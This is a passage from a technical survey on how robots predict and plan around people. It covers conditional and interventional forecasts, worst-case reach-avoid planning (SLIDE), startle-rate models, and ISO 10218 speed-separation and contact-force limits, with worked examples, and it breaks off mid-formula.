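The explicit model led the robot to merge in front from the start because it included the driver's preference for avoiding collisions, which implied that the driver would brake. The network's training data had no examples of a driver responding to another car, so the robot waited for the driver to pass. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't improve its predictions, because it never tried to merge in front and so never recorded a driver making room.

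The network matched the explicit model only when the researchers gave it examples of the best manoeuvre, and it needed about ten times as much data. The method without a human model used several orders of magnitude more data than the network and still did worse.

The researchers then simulated drivers who violated the explicit model's assumptions. Some had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, some panicked when another car came close, and some were aggressive and wanted to stay in front of the robot. The explicit model still performed at least as well as the network in every case.

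But this was partly luck, because the wrong prediction compensated for the robot's short planning horizon. With the aggressive driver, the explicit model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front and earned a higher reward over the whole drive. The robot planned only five steps ahead, and with an accurate prediction, merging would have looked like a bad choice over that short period. In another situation, a wrong prediction and a short horizon could combine to make a bad plan worse.

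Swamy and colleagues expect learned models to overtake explicit ones in general, given enough data of the right kind. An explicit model can also lose its advantage if it starts with no weight on avoiding collisions and its training data contains no examples of drivers reacting to each other, because it then fails in the same situations as the network. The study used only simulated drivers, so it doesn't show which approach works better with people. It suggests that an explicit model is useful when data on people's reactions is scarce, and that a network must be trained on examples of the reactions the robot will depend on.

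### Errors that change the decision

Swamy and colleagues first gave the robot an easier task, in which it approached a driver from behind to get them to leave the lane. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, because in almost all of them the driver moved out of the way. They then designed the merge so that the driver's response would matter more.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this effect in a simple grid world without people. An agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers described each situation. Six, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affected the best action. The other six described distractions, such as an object that moved at random.

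The researchers added errors to the agent's predictions and varied where they fell. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent reached its goal 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. In the better model, all the added error was in the distractions. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the six numbers that mattered.

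The same distinction applies to the doorway, where the robot should go only if the chance that the person keeps walking is below 1 in 6. A robot that predicts 60% when the true chance is 30% still correctly waits, but one that predicts 10% when the true chance is 20% goes when it should wait.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In the grid world, a colour that was irrelevant in one task determined which goal was safe in another.

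Average accuracy can also hide rare failures. Some of the learned models in the grid world had similar average errors but were consistently wrong about infrequent events that decided the outcome. A network that predicts thousands of ordinary drivers correctly could get a good average score while missing the few who make a U-turn from the wrong lane. Designers can check for this by separately scoring predictions at moments when a different prediction would have changed the robot's plan.

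## Influencing people's movements while still able to avoid a collision

Suppose a robot arm and a person are at a table with two mugs and two bottles. Each wants one object, and neither knows which one the other wants. If the robot reaches for a mug first, the person may take something else, and both finish sooner. But the person may also keep reaching for the same mug, and the arm may hit them. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents a robot that tries to influence the person only while it can still avoid a collision.

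A robot that influences a person's movements by reaching needs to predict how the person will probably respond. It also needs to check whether it could still avoid a collision if they respond differently.

### Forecasts with and without the robot's plan

The simplest human models ignore the robot's plan, while a conditional prediction takes it into account. At the table, a forecast that ignores the plan might give a 50% chance that the person takes the blue mug. A conditional forecast might give 20% if the robot reaches for that mug and 70% if it reaches for a bottle. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), the question a self-driving car needs to answer is "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

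A car can drive better when its forecasts of other drivers account for its own plan. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner performed better with these conditional forecasts than with forecasts that left out the plan. With conditional forecasts, it also did about as well as a planner that knew the other drivers' recorded movements in advance. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the recorded drivers were responding to the original car and not to the planner's new route. Most forecasters still ignore the car's plan, according to *INTERACT* (2026), which adds the plan to an existing forecaster without retraining it.

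Driving forecasters learn from huge collections of recordings, but few such collections exist for people working beside robot arms. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, used a formula instead. They assume that a person has an original choice of goal but may switch after seeing where the robot is going. In their simulations, each goal has a cost for the person:

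cost = 2 × distance from the person − 0.9 × distance from the robot's goal + 2 × distance from the original choice

The probability of each goal is then proportional to exp(−β × cost), as in noisy rationality.

Suppose two goals are 1 unit apart, the person is equally far from both, and β = 1. If the person was heading left and the robot also goes left, the formula gives a 25% chance that the person switches. If the robot doesn't know which goal the person originally chose, going left raises its predicted probability that they end up on the right from 50% to 60%. The robot therefore has some influence, but not much over a person who has already decided.

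The researchers tested this model with 21 people, who moved their hand in front of a camera to steer a figure on a screen. Each person collected diamonds alongside three virtual robots, playing four 45-second games with each:

| How the robot chose a diamond | Diamonds collected by the team | Person's hesitation | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the nearest one | 18.9 | 0.95 seconds | 19% |
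| Took the nearest one the person didn't seem to want | 15.2 | 1.20 seconds | 33% |
| Used the conditional forecast | 17.1 | 0.87 seconds | 47% |

The robot with the conditional forecast normally tried not to change the person's choice, but if the person seemed undecided, it tried to lead them to the diamond that would save the team the most travel.

Teams scored highest with the robot that took the nearest diamond, probably because people could easily predict what it would do and work around it. But people enjoyed working with this robot less and felt that it often made them change their minds.

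The researchers also counted 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which they reported as 99.96% safety. The steps made up 84 games, so if each collision was a separate event, there was one every six or seven games. The collisions were harmless because the games were played on a screen, but a factory would not accept a real robot arm that collided this often.

### Why recorded behaviour exaggerates a robot's influence

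A conditional forecast can describe past encounters accurately and still mislead a robot. Suppose a designer has recordings of 100 encounters at a junction, in which a driver could either go or wait. In half of them, the other driver had already slowed down:

| Other driver | Encounters | Driver went | Other driver yielded when the driver went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had already slowed | 50 | 45 | 45 |
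| Had not slowed | 50 | 5 | 1 |

Drivers went 50 times, and the other driver yielded in 46 of those cases, or 92%. A robot that always went would do much worse. It would meet equal numbers of drivers who had slowed and drivers who hadn't, and they would yield

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%

of the time. The 92% is high because drivers mostly went when it was already safe.

This error could easily change the robot's decision. With the rewards from the earlier doorway example, going is worth 2 − 12p points on average, where p is the chance that the other person doesn't yield. The robot would expect to gain an average of 1.04 points but would actually lose an average of 2.8.

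Judea Pearl's theory of causality distinguishes between seeing an action and doing it. If s is whether the other driver had slowed, the two probabilities are

seeing: P(yield | go) = Σ P(s | go) × P(yield | go, s)

doing: P(yield | do(go)) = Σ P(s) × P(yield | go, s)

The only difference is the weight on each kind of encounter. In the recordings, drivers who had slowed get 90% of the weight, because those are the cases where people chose to go. A robot that goes whether or not the driver has slowed should give them 50%.

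If the robot can see whether the other driver has slowed, it can avoid the mistake by using the 100% and 20% figures separately (although five cases are very few to base a decision on). It can't do this for slowing that happens later, while it is carrying out its plan. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) showed that this later slowing can mislead forecasters that take in the robot's whole plan at once. A human driver who accelerates through a junction for two seconds can often do so because the other driver brakes during that time. The forecaster learns to treat the acceleration as evidence of the braking, so it predicts what the other driver would do if they knew the whole plan in advance.

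Tang and colleagues simulated two cars that were each 15 metres from a collision point. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally have given way. Instead, it accelerated hard. Under the conditional forecast, which came from simulations of two human drivers, the other driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. In 10,000 simulations of the manoeuvre, some drivers did not yield, and those who did started braking much later than forecast.

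They proposed *interventional prediction*, which forecasts what people will do if the robot carries out a plan regardless of their reactions. In this forecast, a person's movements at each moment can depend only on what the robot has done by then. They checked whether Trajectron++, the forecasting network that Nakamura and Bansal tested on the stop-sign scene, met this condition.

Researchers divided a car's six-second plan into three equal parts and measured how much each part helped a network predict the first two seconds of other road users' movements. The last two parts each helped about a third as much as the first, though they should not have helped because they cover the time after those movements. When the researchers blocked the connection that gave the network access to later parts of the plan, those parts stopped helping.

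A network with this flaw can score better on standard tests than one without it. On one measure of accuracy, the original network improved on a forecaster without the plan by 13.4%, while the corrected network improved on it by only 4.8%. The researchers could not tell from recordings how much danger the flaw would cause on the road, but they expected it to matter mainly in the small share of scenes where drivers interact closely.

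Blocking the connection also doesn't help the network learn what happens after manoeuvres that nobody tried. Swamy and colleagues' simulated car had this problem with merging. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that recordings show outcomes only for actions that someone took. They recommend filling the gap with interactive simulations or controlled experiments where possible, and stating the assumptions behind any prediction about an untried action.

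### Planning for the worst response

A robot can avoid relying on a forecast by finding the situations in which it would be safe whatever the person did. Researchers call this a *reach-avoid* problem, because the robot has to reach its goal and avoid a collision on the way. The solution is a value V for every state x, which includes the positions and speeds of both the robot and the person:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(x′) } }

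Here g(x) is positive if there is a collision, l(x) is zero or negative if the robot has reached its goal, and x′ is the next state. The planner finds the human action u_H with the worst result for each robot action u_R, then picks the robot action whose worst result is least bad. The inner "min" lets V(x) be zero or negative if the robot reaches its goal, and the outer "max" makes V(x) positive if there is a collision on the way. If V(x) is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal safely from x, whatever the person does.

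For example, suppose the robot has 0.4 metres of clearance and is 0.5 metres from a mug, so g = −0.4 and l = 0.5. The value of the next state depends on what both do:

| Robot's action | Person takes another object | Person goes for the same mug |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the mug | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hold back for a moment | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The worst result of reaching is 0.3 and the worst result of holding back is −0.1, so the robot holds back. The value of its current state is max{−0.4, min{0.5, −0.1}} = −0.1, which means it can still get an object safely but should wait before reaching.

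Computing V exactly means working backwards from every possible ending, which quickly becomes impractical. According to Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, the usual grid method can handle states described by up to about seven numbers, but two arms and four objects need far more. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate V, often by having a robot play against an adversary many times in simulation. The equation guarantees safety only if V is exact, so a robot that uses an estimate needs further checks.

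V can also serve as a *safety filter*, which checks each action another planner proposes and changes only the unsafe ones. In a simple version, the robot carries out the proposed action if the next state has a safe value, and otherwise switches to a backup action. The other planner can then be designed mainly for the task.

A filter can even change the goal. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024) describe a simulation in which someone asks a robot arm to pick up a red bowl. If the filter predicts that the arm will fail, the robot looks for the most similar request it can carry out safely and offers, for instance, to fetch the brown bowl. This influences the person more openly than reaching first does, but it only works if there is time to ask.

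The main drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot plans as if the person were an opponent. Someone at a table could swing their arm at the robot at any moment, so the robot may stay back even though almost nobody would. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that early methods of this kind could make robots too cautious around people.

### Limiting the imagined opponent

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy's method, called SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), keeps the opponent but limits it to responses that a conditional forecast considers plausible. The robot first forecasts several ways in which the person might respond to its plan, each with a probability. It drops any response with a probability below a threshold ε. For each remaining response, it also drops movements that would be very unlikely. The opponent can then use any action between the smallest and largest that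 are left:

V(x, b) = max{ g, min{ l, min over u_R of max over plausible u_H of V(x′, b′) } }

b is the robot's current belief about how the person will respond. Including it in the state lets the robot plan for how its forecast will change once it sees more of the person's movement.

In the mug example, suppose ε is 5%. If the predicted chance that the person will go for the same mug is 3%, the robot ignores that possibility. The worst remaining result of reaching is −0.2, which is better than −0.1 for holding back, so the robot reaches. If the predicted chance is 10%, the robot gives the possibility full weight and holds back.

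Pandya and colleagues simulated the table with two arms, each with two joints, one for the robot and one for the person. The simulated person wanted a different type of object from the robot's, so they would often switch from a bottle to a mug if the robot seemed to be going for a bottle. The researchers ran 1,000 trials with each of five controllers:

| Robot's controller | Collisions | Reached an object within 15 seconds | Average time |
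|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 seconds |
| Simple hand-tuned safeguard | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 seconds |
| Worst case, any response | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 seconds |
| Worst case, limited by a forecast without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 seconds |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 seconds |

SLIDE finished 27% faster than the worst-case planner, and its five extra collisions per 1,000 trials could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain seems to come from including the robot's plan in the forecast, since a forecast without it saved only a tenth of a second.

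The conditional forecast helped by ruling out more of the person's possible responses. Out of a full action range of 20, the ordinary forecast treated an average range of about 12.5 as possible, and the conditional one about 8. When the person was changing their mind, both ranges widened to about 13 or 14, so the robot became more cautious when the person was hardest to predict.

In one trial, the robot and the simulated person both started reaching towards the same part of the table. The SLIDE robot reached for the blue bottle, and after 1.2 seconds the person switched from the bottle to a yellow mug. From the same starting position, the unrestricted worst-case robot kept its arm away from every object until the person had moved aside.

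SLIDE uses the kind of forecast that Tang and colleagues criticised. It uses two seconds of the robot's plan to predict one second of the person's movement. Their criticism should apply less to SLIDE because, in its simulated training data, the software assigned the robot's initial goals at random and the person was the one who adapted. If SLIDE were trained on recordings of two real people, who would both adapt, its forecast could overestimate how readily a partner gives way.

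### People who do not respond as expected

The researchers then tested SLIDE with two kinds of simulated people who were not in the forecast's training data. A stubborn person never changed their goal, and an adversarial person always went for whichever object they thought the robot wanted. Again, there were 1,000 trials with each:

| Simulated person | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
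|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the robot, as in training | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 seconds |
| Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 seconds |
| Adversarial | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 seconds |

The stubborn person caused no more collisions than the adaptable one. In one trial, the robot tried to steer the stubborn person towards the red bottle, but they didn't respond, so it backed off and took the blue bottle. The forecast of their most likely movement was wrong, but what they did was probably still within the plausible range, so the robot had prepared for it.

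Collisions doubled with the adversarial person, who sometimes did the opposite of what the forecasting model had learned to predict. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a future robot could switch to unrestricted worst-case planning when its forecasts are inaccurate. The confidence-based methods described in the previous section could detect this.

Even the adversarial person was reaching for one of the four objects. A real person might drop a mug and lunge for it, or turn to talk to someone and sweep an elbow across the table. These movements could be much further from the forecast, and the tests don't show how often SLIDE would avoid a collision in such cases.

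### What the guarantee depends on

SLIDE relies on an *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that the person's next action is always within the range the robot considers plausible. If the person does something outside that range, the value V no longer guarantees that the robot has a safe way out. The probability of this can exceed the threshold ε, because ε applies to each response separately. For example, a threshold of 5% removes four unusual responses with a probability of 4% each, although there is a 16% chance that the person does one of them.

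Hu measured how much a related system depends on this hypothesis. A simulated car met someone crossing the road and did not know whether the person was on foot or on a Segway, or where they were going. The car's safety filter ruled out possibilities as the car learned more. The simulated person was an opponent trained to cause collisions.

In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe 94.3% of the time and finished its task 99.8% of the time. With a filter that did not learn about the person, it stayed safe only 77.7% of the time and finished only 37.6% of the time. But the opponent discovered how to exploit the car's learning by moving in ways that kept the car unsure what kind of road user it was facing.

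Hu then ran 20,000 trials with a stricter version of the filter, and 438 were unsafe. The car's inference failed in 475 trials, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. When the inference was right throughout, about 0.5% of trials were unsafe.

To turn such a count into a guarantee, Hu uses a statistical bound. If k of N trials fail, a failure rate of ε is a safe upper estimate when

Σ (N choose i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing from i = 0 to k

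Here ε is a failure rate, not SLIDE's threshold. The left-hand side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With β set to 1 in 100,000, the 438 failures give the car a certified safety rate of at least 97.34%.

Hu trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference would probably fail, and excluded them from the test. This removed about 5% of situations and raised the certified figure to 99.21%. In the excluded situations, a real car would have to hand control to a driver or use a more cautious filter. Of the 107 failures that remained, 101 still involved wrong inference.

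This guarantee covers encounters with the same simulated opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent does. That is reasonable for people trying to avoid the car, but less certain for someone who behaves in a way the opponent never tried.

Any robot that sets its safety margin from past encounters faces another difficulty. *Conformal prediction*, the family of methods that Hu uses, can measure how far off past forecasts were and choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of the errors. The 95% holds only if the next encounter resembles the past ones. But the robot drives differently with the new margin, so people respond differently. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this *endogenous distribution shift*.

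Suppose a robot measures how accurate its forecasts are while passing pedestrians at 1 metre, and concludes that it needs a margin of 1.5 metres. Pedestrians may wander more when they have more room, so the robot needs to measure again. Binny and Dixit repeat this process and work out when the margin will stop changing. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes a similar approach and adds an allowance for how much people's behaviour could change each time the robot's policy is updated.

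Hu's guarantee assumes that the safety filter does not change how encounters unfold. That assumption is especially hard to defend for a robot designed to influence people, which is one reason to also keep fixed limits on how fast it moves and how close it gets to people.

### Tests with real people and hardware

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy tested SLIDE only in simulation. Later experiments tested several related ideas on physical robots, but none of those described below has a robot arm reach first for an object that a real person may also want.

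The closest to worst-case planning comes from Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*. Their robot forecasts a path for the person and then looks for the most harmful path close to it:

(distance between the forecast path and the imagined path)² ≤ λ

The designer chooses λ, which sets how far the robot relies on its forecast. At λ = 0, it relies on the forecast entirely, and as λ grows, it prepares for a wider range of movements. In simulations with up to ten people, a larger λ led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

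The forecast still matters when the robot allows for errors in it. Another simulation varied whether the person ignored, avoided or followed the robot, and which of these the robot expected. Near misses were generally least common when the robot expected the right behaviour. A robot that expected people to follow it kept farther away from them but made less progress towards its goal.

Christie and Losey then tested their method with 24 people and a small drone. Participants walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while the drone circled the room, repeatedly crossing their path. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with an existing planner that solves a simplified version of the game.

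The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often with the new method, and completed a similar number of laps. People also felt safer and thought that the drone paid more attention to them. This is good evidence that a robot can plan for bad responses in real time without giving up its task. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from limiting which responses the drone planned for, because the researchers didn't test a drone that prepared for every possible movement. The drone was also trying to stay out of people's way rather than change where they went.

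In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), physical robots lead a person to a point where different goals would require different next actions. For example, if someone might be making pancakes or muffins, a robot could help finish the batter, because the person's next step would show which they wanted. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods the researchers compared it with.

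But the robot and the person took turns, so the robot didn't have to predict whether the person would move their hand away in time. It also assumed that people kept the same goal throughout. Relying on turn-taking or fixed goals would be risky at a table where two arms move at once.

In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot arm took small objects directly from people's hands with a safety filter running. The force stayed below 7 newtons in 95% of trials, which the researchers considered comfortable, although it varied with the object, the arm's position and the person. The filter kept intended contact gentle, whereas a robot that reaches first for a mug has to avoid contact altogether, even though its partner may not have decided whether to let it have the mug.

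## Startled people and limits on robot speed and distance

When a robot arm suddenly comes close, a person may flinch without deciding to. A planner that models people as choosing whether to reach for a mug or a bottle won't predict this, because flinching helps with neither. The flinch can be dangerous even if the robot is moving too slowly to hurt anyone. Someone holding a soldering iron might touch it to their other hand, or jerk an elbow into the robot's path.

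A robot can try to predict which of its movements will startle people and avoid making those movements. It can also keep far enough away, or touch people gently enough, that their reaction matters much less. Industrial safety rules rely mostly on distance and gentle contact.

### Predicting how often people startle

Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, built a human model for involuntary movements. It predicts one number from two others:

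P(involuntary movement | v, d)

Here v is the robot's speed and d is its distance from the person. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability, and the robot slows down whenever its planned speed would raise the probability above that limit. The model needs no information about the person's goals or their trust in the robot.

Suppose that when a robot passes within 10 centimetres of people, 5% of them startle if it moves at 0.25 metres per second and 25% startle if it moves at 1 metre per second, and that the rate rises linearly between those speeds. A designer who accepts a 15% startle rate would limit the robot to 0.625 metres per second at that distance. If fewer people startle at greater distances, the robot could move faster there.

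To measure the real rates, Kirschner and colleagues had 29 people take a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm approached them. The arm moved at 0.25 metres per second or at speeds from 0.55 to 1 metre per second, and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres away. Coders watched videos of the approaches and marked involuntary movements.

The researchers tested the resulting speed limits on another eleven people, aiming to keep the rate of involuntary movements at or below 15%. They report that the method avoided involuntary movements at five of the six stopping distances. At 5 centimetres, one coder put the rate at 19%, so whether the robot met its target there depends partly on who coded the video.

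These samples are too small to estimate a startle rate near 15% precisely. If four of 29 people startled at some speed and distance, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 32%. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be a 9% chance that none of eleven people startled. Repeated approaches to the same people add some information, but less than the same number of approaches to new people would.

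A coder watching video may have trouble telling a small flinch from someone shifting in their chair. Muscle sensors can detect reactions that are hard to see. Castellote, Kofler and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements*, used them on eleven people suspended in an exoskeleton that bent their knees. Most fast movements produced a startle response. But a reflex too weak to move someone's hand won't push it into a blade, so video may be closer to what a safety engineer needs to measure. A more serious limitation is that a simple startle rate counts a slight hunch of the shoulders the same as an arm swinging towards the robot.

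### Getting used to the robot

Castellote and colleagues' exoskeleton usually bent the wearer's left knee. When it occasionally bent the right one instead, people's startle responses were larger and came sooner. This suggests that how much a robot startles someone depends on what the person expects, as well as on the robot's speed and distance.

*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up experiment on involuntary movements. Age, gender, profession and anxiety about technology had no significant effect, but people quickly got used to the robot's motions. In an experiment on interactive training, with a rather young group, habituation was also the only factor with a significant effect.

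Habituation can make an average startle rate misleading. Suppose 30% of people startle the first time a robot approaches and 5% startle on each of the next five approaches. The average is about 9%, which meets a 15% target, but the rate on the first approach is twice the target. A few harmless approaches before someone picks up a tool could therefore be a simple precaution. A robot in a shop or a hospital corridor can't rely on habituation, because most people there are meeting it for the first time.

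Hamad and colleagues combine the startle limit with the Safe Motion Unit, which uses injury data to keep the robot slow enough that a collision wouldn't cause serious harm. A robot that satisfies both limits is less likely to startle someone and less likely to injure them if it does. A later version plans the robot's path and speed together, so the robot can take a less startling route instead of only slowing down.

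### A person who may walk straight at the robot

The safety rules for industrial robots contain a much simpler human model. In *speed-and-separation monitoring*, the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it, even if the person walks straight towards it at a fixed speed.

The standard in force is ISO 10218-2, whose second edition ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, published in February 2025. It incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for workplaces that people share with robots. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain, the new edition moved the specification's separation formulas into a binding annex. The minimum distance is

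S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes the terms. S_h is how far the person can move before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before being detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

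Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use realistic values for a factory arm. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and a single allowance of 0.25 metres covers the last three terms. The robot then needs 0.1 seconds of braking to stop from 0.25 metres per second, and 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second:

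| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.40 m | 0.88 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.04 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.01 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 0.70 m | 1.48 m |

In both cases, the distance the person is assumed to walk is more than half the total. Even a barely moving robot needs 0.49 metres, because the person can walk 0.24 metres before the robot reacts.

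Engineers can also rearrange the formula to find the fastest permitted speed at a given distance. If the person is 1 metre away, this robot may move towards them at 0.56 metres per second, because they might start walking. If they were certain to stand still, it could go at 1.6 metres per second, almost three times as fast.

Better equipment recovers some of that speed. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a lightweight arm that reacted in 0.1 seconds and braked twice as hard, with cameras accurate to 4 millimetres. When the arm moves at 1 metre per second, their formula requires only 0.80 metres between arm and person, even though it assumes a faster person, at 2 metres per second.

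Factories often use a simpler arrangement. In the cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective one. The paper proposes tracking where workers usually stand and adjusting the fields to suit, while keeping the calculated safety distance to protect anyone who does something unusual.

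Speed-and-separation monitoring works the same way whether a person is attentive, distracted or startled, as long as they move no faster than the formula assumes. An engineer can check it with a stopwatch and a tape measure, while the computed worst cases in the previous section are much harder to check. A person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped and cut themselves on a sharp tool.

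The rule also makes some startle predictions unnecessary. With Parma and colleagues' values, the robot would have to stop about half a metre from the person, so it could not make the close approaches that Kirschner and colleagues tested. Startle limits matter more for robots that are allowed to work within touching distance.

### Limits on how hard a robot may touch someone

A robot that hands over a part or guides a patient's arm can't stay half a metre away. *Power and force limiting* lets it touch people while moving, but limits the force and pressure of any contact. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new standard gives limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. The annex containing these limits is not binding, but the main text refers to them and requires engineers to measure contact forces and pressures.

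The standard treats two kinds of contact differently. In *transient contact*, the robot bumps into a body part that can move away. In *quasi-static contact*, it traps the body part, for example by pressing a hand against a table.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k to a force F takes energy F²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

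v_max = F_max ÷ √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

m_r is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact, and m_h is the effective mass of the body part.

As an illustration, suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, the robot's effective mass is 4 kilograms and the hand's mass is 0.6 kilograms. If the hand is free to move, m is 0.52 kilograms and the robot may travel at up to 0.76 metres per second. If the hand is against a table, it can't recoil, so m rises to 4 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.27 metres per second. A robot that can't tell whether a hand is trapped would have to use the lower speed.

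The energy of a collision depends on how fast the robot and the person approach each other, so a startled movement towards the robot can raise the energy above what the limit allows for. If the robot is moving at 0.76 metres per second and the hand jerks towards it at 0.5 metres per second, the collision has about 2.75 times the energy that the limit allowed for. This is a good reason to combine contact limits with a model of startle.

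Force alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a sharp object is. A force of 150 newtons produces a pressure of 150 newtons per square centimetre when spread over one square centimetre, but 3,000 when concentrated on an edge of 5 square millimetres. The standard therefore covers pressure as well as force, and recommends measures such as rounded edges, larger contact areas and soft surfaces. These measures would not suit a knife for chopping vegetables, so a robot using one still needs to keep the blade away from people.

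ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, it says, engineers can validate only a particular application as collaborative. The application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task, so an arm that is safe with a foam gripper may be unsafe with a screwdriver.

Contact limits let people and robots work closer together, but the robot often has to move slowly. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements to make even simple installations more expensive. They suggest separation monitoring will often be better for jobs that need a fast robot.

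### Does human-aware motion do better?

Parma and colleagues compared ordinary separation monitoring with a controller that predicts the person's movement while the robot brakes. Ordinary monitoring assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The predictive controller uses the person's measured speed and assumes that they will keep speeding up or slowing down at the same rate. At that rate, someone approaching at 1 metre per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second will stop after 0.25 metres. Ordinary monitoring would allow 0.88 metres for the same person if the robot were moving at 1 metre per second.

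The researchers simulated a robot arm moving objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded earlier. They tested the prediction in two controllers. One could leave its planned path freely, while the other could slow down and had to stay close to the path:

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring on a fixed path | 41 | 100% |
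| Prediction, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Prediction, kept close to the path | 789 | 93% |

The ordinary robot took about six minutes per lap, and the third took 19 seconds. The robot that could leave its path freely was fastest, but it swung into the person's workspace and missed more than a third of its planned points.

Some of the improvement probably came from being able to move around the person rather than from prediction. The ordinary robot had to stay exactly on its path, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The recorded person also couldn't react to the robot's swerves.

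The predictive controller also provides somewhat less protection. In a test with a real arm and live tracking, the robot sometimes kept moving towards the person after the predicted separation had fallen below the minimum, because the person had approached too quickly for the robot to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety allowance, which would presumably reduce the speed gain.

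In a trial by Tusseyeva and colleagues, 48 people sorted small parts while a robot arm moved cubes beside them. One version of the robot stayed on a fixed path and slowed down near the person. The other replanned its path around the person's current position. Both followed the same basic separation rule, but the replanning robot's was slightly stricter.

The fixed-path robot took an average of 19.99 seconds to move a cube, and the replanning robot took 11.76 seconds. But when people ranked four versions of the robot from safest (1) to least safe (4), the fixed-path robot had an average rank of 2.15 and the replanning robot had 2.77. The replanning robot sometimes moved faster and was harder to predict. The time it saves depends on the task, because a detour is quicker only if the person would otherwise block the way for a few seconds.

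The other two versions slowed down further when the person's heart rate rose. An increase of 10 beats per minute above their usual rate cut the permitted speed by a quarter. This made the robot 13% to 15% slower at the task without making people feel safer. With the fixed path, people felt slightly less safe, perhaps because the robot stopped more often.

A robot may do better if it plans to avoid causing stress instead of waiting for signs of it. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* describes an experiment that measured people's stress as a robot arm approached different parts of their body at different speeds and distances. Like the startle model, these measurements let a robot choose calmer movements in advance, and a planner that used them reduced stress in a later test.

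### Robots that walk, and robots in homes

A factory arm that detects a person can usually stop and hold still. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and if it loses power it may fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study from August 2026, shows how this complicates even a simple safety barrier. Its light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone entering the robot's area, has to stand at least this far from the robot:

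S = K × T + C

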